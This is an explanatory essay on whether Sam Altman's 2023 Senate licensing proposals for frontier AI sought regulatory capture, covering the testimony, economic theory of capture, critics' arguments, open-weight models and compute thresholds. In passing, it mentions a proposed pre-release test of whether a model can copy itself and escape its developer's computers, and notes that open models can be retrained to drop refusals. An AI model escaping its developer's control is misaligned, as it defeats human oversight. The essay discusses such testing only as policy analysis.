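# Did Sam Altman's licensing proposals seek regulatory capture?

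## What Altman asked the Senate for in May 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a United States Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers would need a government permit to build or release certain systems, and the government could revoke it. Critics, including the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, said this would protect OpenAI and a few other leading firms from competitors. They were alleging regulatory capture, in which regulation is bent to serve the regulated industry, or its leading firms, instead of the public. Altman replied that the rules should apply only to developers of frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, and should exempt small companies and open-source work.

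When Altman testified, ChatGPT was less than six months old, and GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model, was two months old. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) described OpenAI's unusual structure, in which a nonprofit controlled the business and capped what investors could earn, and Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to the business. Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had long criticised the AI methods of the day.

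The senators received Altman warmly. O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*, that Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before the hearing. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them" (official transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024).

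### The proposal

Altman began cautiously, saying in his opening statement that the government "might consider" a "combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability. His written statement proposed "licensing or registration". Registration requires a developer to tell the government what it is building but not to wait for approval, so it cannot keep a competitor out of the market as the refusal of a licence can. Had Altman stayed with registration, his critics would have had much less to object to.

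Altman was less cautious under questioning. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, noted that nobody may build a nuclear power plant without a licence and asked whether AI tools should need one too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman said. Graham wanted an agency that could withdraw licences as well as grant them, so that a company would know it could lose its business. Altman agreed that an agency should clearly have that power.

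Altman gave the fullest version of his proposal to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who had asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and make licence holders comply with safety standards. The standards would focus on dangerous capabilities and set specific tests that a model must pass before release. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. He would also require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency, who could say whether a model met the stated thresholds.

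Altman did not say whether the agency would license a company once and then supervise it, or would sign off on every new model. The second option, known as pre-release approval, is much stricter because officials can hold up a single product. His other answers suggest he leaned towards it. When Peter Welch of Vermont said that AI systems, like nuclear reactors, should not be built without a licence and independent testing, Altman called it "a great analogy".

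Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii could not picture a licensing scheme for a tool with so many uses. Altman told her he wanted licences for models approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and not for the models of 2023. He repeated the point in his written answers of 22 June, *Questions for the Record* (2023), where he supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. He conceded that nobody had yet settled how to define such models or how to avoid burdening smaller firms with needless rules.

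Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked him to attempt the definition. Altman said the easiest line would be a compute threshold, based on the number of calculations used to train a model. He preferred a capability threshold, based on what the model can do, and gave as examples a model that could help create new biological agents and one that could manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs. The second example is hard to reconcile with what he had told Hirono. Marcus had already cited research in which chatbots of the time changed their users' opinions, so on a plain reading some models of 2023 would have needed a licence after all.

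### A licence, a test, an audit and a lawsuit

Altman's answers combined several kinds of rule, and the argument over his motives depends on distinguishing them. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, a licensing law would require the developer to get the government's permission first, and the work would have to stop if the government refused or later revoked the permit. A test measures how much the model helps with making the virus. The result has no consequence unless a rule attaches one, and OpenAI was already testing GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities voluntarily. In an audit, outsiders check whether the developer did what it promised or what the law requires, including whether it ran its tests honestly. Under liability rules, the developer doesn't need permission, but if someone makes the virus with the model's help, the people who fall ill can sue, and a court can order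 the developer to pay.

The difference matters a great deal to new companies. Economists call any cost or rule that new competitors must overcome a "barrier to entry", and a company already established in a market an "incumbent". A licence, or a compulsory pass mark in a test, lets an official stop a new company before it has sold anything. Audits add a fixed cost that is harder for a small firm to bear than a large one, but an unfavourable audit does not by itself keep a firm out of the market. Liability costs nothing at first, though fear of a ruinous judgment may deter a small company's investors.

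Lawmakers can also combine these tools. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) propose a federal licence for every frontier model, based on compulsory audits. Approved private auditors would carry out the audits to standards set by a neutral technical agency. After a set time, the audit would count as approved, which addresses a common fear about licensing, that officials can block a product by doing nothing. Illinois has already enacted a yearly outside audit requirement for large models.

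### Rules for uses, or a right to sue

Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, asked Congress to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She compared AI to a wrench, which a worker may use on both a desk and an aeroplane, though the rules for each product depend on how it is used. She wrote that regulating generative AI as such would be "a serious error". Under IBM's approach, which it called "precision regulation", the strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, which the government would define clearly. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, such as credit decisions and police investigations, companies would have to assess the likely effects and test for bias.

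Senators challenged the idea of regulating AI by its uses. Graham asked Montgomery whether there should be an agency for AI, and she said she didn't think so. He asked whether these tools should need a licence, and she said "some of them, potentially, yes". Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a rule about uses is hard to apply to it. This is a good objection, and it is stronger for the harms that worried Altman most, because someone seeking a model's help with a biological weapon would not comply with a requirement to file an impact assessment.

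IBM later argued explicitly that licensing would lead to regulatory capture. In an article that IT-Online carried, the company warned that a licensing regime would "cement the market power of a few players" and hurt open-source developers. The Daily Tribune (2025) reported that an IBM official made the same case two years after the hearing. IBM sells AI to businesses, as OpenAI does, so its objection deserves some of the suspicion that fell on Altman's proposal.

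Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, preferred to rely on the courts. He said Congress could create a federal right of action so that anyone harmed by generative AI could sue the company, including through a class action. Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people couldn't already sue. Marcus was willing to keep lawsuits as one tool but thought they were too slow, since a case can take a decade, and he saw gaps in the law in areas like mass misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat of a suit is powerful in itself. He may well be right about ordinary injuries, but the threat is weaker for a catastrophe because no company could pay for the damage.

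Neither company took up his idea. In the hearing, Montgomery agreed that IBM's support for a duty of care was consistent with a private right to sue. Less than three weeks later, in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), she asked Congress to leave enforcement to expert agencies "rather than through a private right of action". Altman, who was much vaguer about liability than about licences, wrote that developers, companies that build on their models, and users should share responsibility, each for the choices they control. He warned that overly strict liability could lead to heavily restricted products.

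### What regulatory capture means

Hawley preferred courts because agencies, he said, "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". The usual starting point for this idea in economics is *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state can compel people, which no company can, and an industry may want to use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes for its products (or promote goods that sell alongside them), or fix prices. Keeping rivals out is often worth more than a subsidy, because new firms would enter the industry to share the subsidy. Industries tend to win these contests because a small group of producers with much at stake organises more easily than a mass of consumers,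 a point Stigler drew from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021).

Stigler cited examples from airlines, banking and trucking. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the main American airline routes, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had used its powers to cut the entry of new banks by 60 percent. The number of federally licensed trucking firms fell while the freight they carried grew immensely, even though regulators received more than 5,000 applications for new certificates each year.

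These cases complicate Altman's comparisons. In June he reminded the senators that licences are common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Airlines and banks are on Stigler's list. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a summary of the economist Sam Peltzman's views, adds drugs, because large firms can manage the high cost of proving a new medicine safe and effective far better than small innovators can. But Peltzman's claim is milder than Stigler's. A rule can make people safer and still favour big companies, and few would abolish drug approval for that reason.

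Carrigan and Coglianese make a related criticism in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. They point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, and they argue that he assumed a conflict between the industry's interest and the public's without showing it. The accusation against Altman therefore requires more than proof that OpenAI would have gained from licensing. There must also be some reason to think that the public would have lost, or that Altman proposed licensing for the sake of that gain.

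The term also covers two opposite outcomes. Stigler mostly had in mind strict rules that keep rivals out but that incumbents can afford to follow. People also speak of capture when rules are weak because the regulator has grown too close to the companies it oversees. Carrigan and Coglianese mention the mortgage crisis, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident, all of which brought accusations that regulators had been too subservient to industry. A company that wants to shut out rivals will ask for demanding laws that it can meet itself, whereas one that wants little oversight will fight demanding laws or ask for vague ones. If OpenAI opposed a strict bill, that would weaken the charge that it sought to exclude competitors and might strengthen the charge that it sought to escape control.

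Both worries came up at the hearing. When Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman's answer included rules that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not. Marcus then said, "The other obvious peril is regulatory capture." He described a kind of greenwashing in which "nothing really happens", except that small firms are kept out by "so much burden that only the big players can do it". Such a scheme would deter newcomers without making anyone safer. Marcus still supported the plan. He had answered "Absolutely" when Graham asked him about an agency, and he wanted a safety review before release like the one for new drugs. He thought the agency should be designed to prevent capture, while Hawley treated the risk as a reason to look for another approach.

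Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who chaired the hearing, worried mainly that an agency would be too weak. He told the witnesses that without money and scientists of its own, their companies would "run circles around" it. The agency would need to hire people who understood the technology, and in 2023 many of them worked for those companies. Kennedy had asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new system. Altman said, "I love my current job," and offered to send the senator some names instead. Because Kennedy had raised the subject, the offer doesn't prove anything about Altman's intentions, but an agency that recruits on the advice of the firms it licenses is close to what Hawley feared.

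## The case that licensing would protect the leading companies

In the months after the hearing, investors and AI researchers took up Marcus's remark about capture and repeatedly accused OpenAI and its closest rivals of seeking it. They said that compliance costs would hurt small companies most, that open-weight models might be unable to meet a licence's conditions at all, and that the leading companies were exaggerating the dangers of AI to get such rules. Only the last claim is about motives, and licensing could drive small companies out of business even if Altman believed everything he told the Senate.

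### The cost of complying

A company that needs a licence has to pay for lawyers, safety tests, outside auditors and staff to deal with the agency. Much of this cost is fixed, because it depends on the rules and hardly at all on how many customers the company has. As an illustration, a fixed cost of $5 million a year would be 50 percent of revenue for a start-up with revenue of $10 million, but 0.05 percent for a company with revenue of $10 billion. A start-up may also have to pay its staff for months while it waits for a decision, with nothing yet to sell.

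Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), said on a podcast in July 2023 that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" in which an AI business would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*). In TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, Aswin Prabhakar, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, said that large firms already have the money and expertise to absorb the cost, which creates "a moat around the established players".

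Some critics saw the same problem in much milder rules. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report to the government but not to wait for its approval. Ala Shaabana of the Opentensor Foundation, which promotes open AI, nonetheless told TechNewsWorld that only companies like Meta, OpenAI and Google would get through the red tape of having their models approved.

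In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, which he submitted to a Senate forum soon afterwards, Ng objected to burdensome reporting as well as licensing, saying either could "pull up the ladder" behind the companies that had already climbed it. To avoid this, he proposed that AI rules become stricter as a product reaches more people, just as American workplace safety rules are stricter for large employers than for small ones. A company whose chatbot has 100 million users can do more harm than a research project with 100, and it can afford more lawyers. In the example above, the start-up would pay nothing if the law exempted it, as Altman said he wanted.

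Ng disliked the most obvious way of drawing that line, a compute threshold, and compared it to regulating electric motors by horsepower. A 100-horsepower motor suits a car and a 2-horsepower motor suits a blender, but either could run machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. Like Montgomery of IBM, he wanted rules for uses instead. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a small motor can drive the laboratory equipment, whereas a model with little knowledge of virology can't help much with a virus, and more computation has generally produced models with more knowledge. Ng later accepted special duties for leading developers. In NBC News' *An AI pioneer says the technology is 'limited' and won't replace humans*, he backed transparency laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

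### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. People often call such models open source, though the developer may keep the training data and code private. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as an online service, so it can watch for misuse, block an account, alter the model or switch it off. A developer who publishes a model's parameters gives up that control over the copies people download.

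Suppose a licence required developers to monitor how people used a model and to withdraw it if it later failed a safety test. OpenAI could comply within hours. Meta, which released its Llama 2 model for anyone to download in July 2023, could not, because the copies would be on other people's computers. The condition would apply to every company, but it would in effect ban releasing models for download. Exempting small firms wouldn't solve this, since Meta is one of the largest companies in the world. Prabhakar saw a similar problem with liability, since volunteers may stop contributing to open projects if a court can hold them responsible for what strangers do with the result.

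Critics thought this suited the leading companies well. In a memo that leaked in May 2023, a Google researcher warned that open-source developers were "quietly eating our lunch". DailyAI quotes the researcher's claim that they were doing with $100 what Google struggled to do with $10 million. Stigler had listed the suppression of substitutes among the favours an industry seeks from the state, and by the researcher's account open models were becoming a good substitute.

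Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, made this argument at a conference in Los Angeles in September 2023 and named Altman. Mollman (2023), in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, describes him quoting Stigler, showing a headline about Altman's Senate testimony and remarking, "Sam's just getting started." Gurley said the incumbents visiting Washington were "spreading a negative open-source message" because open source was their biggest threat. His evidence came from other industries. Benchmark had invested in Tropos Networks, whose equipment let cities offer free wireless internet, and Gurley said Verizon and Comcast had used lobbyists to push protective bills through the Pennsylvania legislature. This is good evidence that incumbents sometimes lobby for laws that protect them, but no evidence that OpenAI did.

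Open-source developers worried about concentration more generally. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, told TIME that efforts like his were an essential counterweight to big technology companies. LeCun feared that a few companies would control "people's entire digital diet" if regulation killed open-source AI. On 1 November 2023 he wrote that regulating products was fine, and necessary for something like driving assistance, but that he opposed regulating research and development, particularly through limits on computation.

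Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for their work on the methods behind modern AI, rejected the case for openness. "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," he wrote on 31 October. The comparison is crude, but a developer's inability to recall an open model also makes a dangerous one hard to contain. An agency would be doing its job if it refused a licence to a model that could help someone make a virus, but if the model could not, the refusal would needlessly shut out a competitor. The complaint about open models therefore depends on how dangerous they are, and critics accused the leading companies of misleading the public about that danger.

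### The charge of exaggeration

Andreessen (2023) made the accusation in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, three weeks after the hearing. He used a story that economists tell about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they believed drink was ruining the country, and bootleggers profited from it because it closed down the legal sellers. The Baptists of AI sincerely fear a catastrophe, he wrote, while its bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more in a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and he cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after which the American banks that had been "too big to fail" grew much larger. The timing does not prove that the law caused their growth. When Confino asked which "big companies" Andreessen had in mind, a spokesperson for his firm declined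 to give examples.

On 29 October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in a post reproduced by DailyAI that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Hassabis said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments.

Two days later LeCun joked that at least one big company, meaning Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk". He then insisted that he had never used the word "lying" and granted that some of the leaders were "genuinely worried", according to VentureBeat. He blamed a superiority complex, which led them to think AI was safe in their own hands but not in the public's. This is a different charge from greed, but smaller companies would be no better off if the people seeking control of the industry were sincere.

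In the *Australian Financial Review* on 30 October, Ng accused "large tech companies" of creating fear so that they would not have to compete with open source. He said that two bad ideas, that AI might drive humanity extinct and that burdensome licensing would make AI safer, had together produced the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of requiring licences for AI (SiliconANGLE, *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction*, 2023).

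Andrew Ng was certainly attacking Altman's policy, since Altman had asked Congress for licences, but it is less clear whether he thought that Altman in particular was stirring up fear for profit. Ng "didn't name names", as Business Insider (2023) noted. In 80 Level's *Google Brain Founder*, his remark about a "standard regulatory capture playbook" appears just after a passage on Altman's Senate testimony, but the outlet made that connection. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter in his newsletter The Batch, Ng blamed "some lobbyists for large companies" and said he did not doubt that many worried people were sincere. Altman, whom Ng had taught at Stanford, replied at Cambridge University a few days later that he had "respect for Andrew" but disagreed, according to Capital Brief.

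The accusation has since found other targets. In 2026 the investor David Sacks directed it at Amodei, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Critics had one piece of evidence from inside OpenAI, an interview Sutskever gave to Vincent in March 2023 for *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. OpenAI had just launched GPT-4 without disclosing how it had built the model, although it had promised at its founding to collaborate freely with others. "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever said of the earlier approach. He expected that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise". To a sceptic, it looked as if OpenAI had begun to stress the dangers of sharing only once it had something valuable to sell.

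Sutskever had also admitted that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". When asked at Stanford in April whether safety or money had driven the decision, he again pointed to competition, saying that OpenAI was "in the competitive phase" and that safety would become the main reason as models grew more capable (Stanford eCorner, *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, 2023). He also gave the critics' best argument, that openness prevents a few companies from concentrating power.

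This is damaging, though less so than it seems. Sutskever was explaining OpenAI's own publishing choices rather than arguing for legal limits on what others publish. A company trying to disguise a commercial motive as a safety concern would also be unlikely to have its chief scientist tell journalists that competition came first. His prediction has also held up poorly at OpenAI, which he later left. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company joined Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft in publishing an open letter about open source in July 2026. Anthropic did not sign it, according to Willison (2026).

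### Sincere fears and mistaken ones

Hinton replied to Ng on 31 October that the idea of a big-tech conspiracy behind the fear of extinction did not fit with his own decision to leave Google "so that I could speak freely about the existential threat".

Hinton has since given a less dramatic account of leaving Google. In December 2025 he told Zhao (2025) that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had timed his departure so he could talk to the *New York Times*. In Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks*, he called the story of the honest scientist who had to leave Google "a myth". His departure is therefore weaker evidence of how much he was willing to give up for his beliefs. But he did leave, and he had no AI company of his own to protect when he gave his warnings.

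Hinton's reply also answered a broader charge than Ng had made. Ng accepted that many people's fears were sincere but complained that companies exploited them. The same day, LeCun told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to put AI research under lock and key. In Andreessen's terms, Hinton is a "Baptist", a sincere advocate of regulation. His sincerity does not rule out that others are "bootleggers", who support regulation because they would profit from it.

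The academics make it hard to believe that companies invented the danger. In October 2023 Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts published a policy paper asking companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, VentureBeat reported. Such a rule would take the same share from small and large laboratories, so it would not favor incumbents the way fixed costs do. Bengio later founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, according to Fortune (2025). Andreessen argues that anyone who draws a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. The same reasoning would lead us to distrust cancer researchers about cancer, and an academic's salary does not depend on keeping start-ups out of the AI market.

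Ng tried to show that people who sincerely feared extinction from AI were wrong. In his Senate statement, he estimated the chance of one route to extinction over the next hundred years. He put the chance that a leading AI system would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000. He put the chance that other AI systems would fail to spot or stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that it would gain the means to kill everyone also at less than 1 in 100. Multiplied together, these give a chance of less than 1 in 10 million.

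Ng offered the figure as an illustration and admitted that some of his assumptions were debatable. It covers a single scenario, and each number is a guess. The second number is especially doubtful, because AI systems built with similar methods may share faults, which would make one a poor guard against another. Ng gave no number for bioweapons, which had worried Altman more in his testimony. He argued that following advice is much harder than getting it. ChatGPT can tell you how to train for an Olympic medal, for example, but winning one remains very difficult. That was a reasonable view of the models of 2023, but Altman had told Hirono that he wanted licences for much more capable ones.

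### What the accusers stood to gain

The critics also had money at stake. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it can afford to give models away. It gains when outside developers improve those models and when rivals cannot charge much for similar ones. LeCun worked for Meta, and Andreessen sat on its board while his firm, a16z, invested in AI start-ups. a16z has since built its own political programme, which it presents as defending new companies against entrenched ones. Mollman pointed out that venture capitalists may profit if their start-ups can challenge the leaders. Ng runs AI Fund, which also invests in start-ups, and he disclosed a connection to one of them in his Halloween letter and in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023). Hugging Face is also a business, and its investors include Salesforce.

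In December 2023 Meta and IBM, which had its own objections to licensing, launched the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development. *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023), an Associated Press report published in The Star that month, described technology leaders on both sides of the debate over open AI as "lobbying hard to make sure the new rules work in their favour".

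The critics may still be right. LeCun, who has left Meta to start his own company, was still arguing in 2026 that fears of AI were overblown, in a keynote transcribed by Belshaw (2026) in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. Andreessen himself wrote that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". A company that makes smoke alarms will profit from a law that requires one in every home. That is a good reason to check its figures on fire deaths, but the figures may be correct, and the company's motives don't affect how well the alarms work.

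A speaker's interest in a policy matters more when outsiders can't check what the speaker tells them. Anyone with a draft law and a company's accounts can estimate the cost of compliance, so it hardly matters that Andreessen would gain from a low one. The danger of an unreleased model is harder to check, because its developer knows things about the model that nobody else does. The public has to rely partly on Altman's word when he warns about such models, and on Meta's when it offers reassurance about a model it is about to give away. Tests by people whom neither company pays would help in both cases, and Altman had asked the Senate for independent audits along with the licence.

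## Altman's reply that only frontier models should be licensed

Altman answered the charge of regulatory capture before most of his critics made it. When Ossoff asked him at the Senate hearing which systems a law should cover, he first said it should leave alone smaller companies, open-source models and researchers working on a small scale. He then suggested a threshold, based on computation or capability, above which developers would need a licence. Models below it could go ahead "with a different framework", according to the transcript from the Senate Judiciary Committee.

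Altman never described that framework. He told Ossoff that some rules might still be necessary. He was blunter with Welch, saying that the pressure should fall mostly on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, but that start-ups and open-source developers were not exempt: "We still need them to comply with things." He reasoned that a smaller model can also do great harm. The Verge found him "less clear" about licensing smaller developers. The vagueness matters because a duty to label AI-generated images, which Altman had recommended to Hirono, would cost a start-up almost nothing, but a yearly audit might cost more than the start-up earned.

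Altman clarified his position within days, after critics on social media complained that licences would favour wealthy companies. "Regulatory capture is bad, and we shouldn't mess with models below the threshold," he said, as Fox Business reported. He added that open-source models and small start-ups were "obviously important".

On 22 May, six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out the exemption in an OpenAI post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It proposes an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely the developer could deploy its system. Companies and open-source projects could build models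 below "a significant capability threshold" without such regulation, including "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits".

That settled what Altman had left vague about audits, but the post exempted weak models rather than small companies. The exemption would cover a weak model from Google but not a strong one from a start-up with five employees, so small developers would need no licence only until they could build something powerful.

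### An exemption that covered OpenAI's own products

The post also described the risks of 2023's AI systems as "commensurate with other Internet technologies". The blog Jabberwocking took this to mean that ChatGPT and everything else OpenAI sold should go unregulated, and that the rules would cover only systems some 20 years away. It called the plan "no effective regulation at all".

Twenty years now looks much too long, and OpenAI had said in its post that AI might surpass experts in most fields within ten. But the objection was fair in 2023, when Altman was asking for a requirement that would not yet apply to his own company. It also counts against the charge that he wanted to shut out competitors, because a licence that no company needed yet would not have excluded any of them.

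Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Verge that licensing might become a "superficial checkbox exercise", in which companies point to their licences and escape liability when their systems go wrong. Her concern, like the one raised in Jabberwocking, was that capture would leave the rules too weak. Narrowing the proposal to answer Ng and Andreessen left Altman more exposed to this complaint.

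### What Altman stood to gain

At the hearing Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. "No. I'm paid enough for health insurance," Altman said. "I have no equity in OpenAI." Marcus, sitting next to him, told the senators that Altman was visibly sincere about his fears.

OpenAI's web page *Our structure* (2023) was more exact about Altman's equity. He held none directly but had an indirect interest through a small investment in OpenAI by a fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its capped-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and removed the caps on investors' returns. Altman received no shares in the restructuring.

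Altman held no shares in OpenAI, which removes the most obvious financial motive, but a chief executive can want his company to win for other reasons. Patrick Hedger of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns for smaller government, thought Altman's motives hardly mattered. He told Fox Business that he saw "some noble intentions" in the proposal, but that companies able to comply with a licensing scheme would take advantage of it anyway.

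An email that emerged in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman is harder to explain away. On 1 October 2022, seven months before the hearing, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board about releasing a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, before Stability AI, a company known for open models, or anyone else did. He said that such a release would discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

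GPT-3 dated from 2020 and fell far below any threshold that Altman described to the Senate. The developers he hoped to discourage in October were therefore much the same people he called "obviously important" in May. Giving a product away to weaken competitors is an ordinary commercial tactic, and the public would have gained a free model, so the email does not show that he wanted licensing to weaken competitors too. But it does show that he thought about how to keep new competitors from raising money, which makes it hard to believe that he never considered how licensing would affect them.

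### A frontier that few can afford

Cory Booker of New Jersey asked Altman twice about the concentration of power in AI. Altman replied that only a small number of companies would be able to train true frontier models, "just because of the resources required". If he was right, a licence would exclude hardly any companies that training costs had not already excluded, because a company that spends $100 million on training a model can also afford $5 million for lawyers and auditors.

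Altman saw some benefit in having few frontier developers, since the government would have fewer to watch, though he wanted enough of them to give consumers a choice. Everyone else could build products on OpenAI's models through its API, a paid service that connects other companies' software to the models. He said this had already produced a "Cambrian explosion" of new businesses. Booker was not convinced. He had heard similar promises about earlier technologies, and he thought AI would probably stay in the hands of "a few players who already control so much".

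Altman's reply holds for the typical start-up, which would not train a frontier model anyway. It is weaker for the few companies rich enough to challenge OpenAI, because an official could delay or stop their progress by withholding a licence. The businesses that use OpenAI's API do not make up for a lost competitor, because they are OpenAI's customers and OpenAI decides what they pay and what they may do.

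### Can an open model meet the conditions?

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, made the fullest case for regulating only frontier models. Its two dozen authors came from universities, research institutes and companies, and included Jade Leung and Miles Brundage of OpenAI, both of whom the company had thanked in its May post. The paper defines frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

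The paper argued that companies were unlikely to regulate themselves well enough. It called for governments and outside experts to help develop safety standards and update them quickly. Regulators would also need to see what developers were doing, through compulsory disclosure, monitoring and protection for whistleblowers. The paper discussed licensing as one way to make developers comply.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, replied to the paper within days. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) points out that many of the paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, but his main argument does not depend on their motives. He notes that a large language model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee such a tool will never do harm. A developer who must give that guarantee therefore cannot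 release the model openly and can only offer the public a restricted service such as ChatGPT.

Howard then argues that everyone outside the few companies with full access would be at a great disadvantage if AI became as powerful as the paper warns it could, so they would try to obtain a full model of their own. Large companies and governments could train one for "$100m or so", and others could turn to bribery, blackmail or theft. To prevent this, he says, governments would have to monitor even personal computers, because volunteers can link their machines over the internet and train a model together. A licensing board would be well worth capturing, because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world.

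Like Montgomery and Ng, he would regulate how people use models instead. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks first. If a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, he would secure the printers. He admits that securing them would be a big job, but a smaller one than controlling the world's computers.

The weak point in this argument is the word "guarantee". Aviation authorities license airliners without guaranteeing that none will crash, and an AI agency could likewise require low risk rather than no risk. An open-weight developer might meet such a standard by showing that its model was too weak in virology to help a terrorist. Howard also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful because models do harm only when someone uses them. Yet he warns in the same essay that thieves will steal models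 from the companies that develop them, which can happen even if a model is never released.

His objection is much stronger for models that do have a dangerous ability. Altman told Ossoff that the law should limit both what a released model can do and what people do with it. An open-weight developer cannot make such limits last, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. A licence could therefore rule out open release for models above the threshold, even though Altman said open source was important.

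### The trouble with a fixed line

The number of developers this affects depends on where the threshold lies, and better algorithms keep changing that. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that developers need about six times less computation each year to reach the same capability. Over three years, that compounds to a factor of about 216. Suppose a model needs 10^26 operations, costing $100 million, to reach some dangerous capability. If the price of computation stays the same, both figures fall as follows.

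| Years later | Operations needed | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $17 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $2.8 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $460,000 |

The estimate is an average, and some abilities may get cheaper more slowly. But even if the cost fell only threefold each year, half the estimated pace, it would be below $4 million in three years.

Under a fixed capability threshold, which Altman preferred, only a company with $100 million to spend would need a licence in the first year, but by the third year a university department or a small start-up might need one too. The law would then cover the people Altman wanted to spare, even though no one had amended it. OpenAI has since acknowledged that the risks of powerful models "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories".

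A fixed compute threshold fails in the opposite way. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, the small developer who reaches the dangerous capability with 4.6 × 10^23 needs no licence. Large developers' models can also fall below it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the computation had typically been too high. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a model exceeds the threshold.

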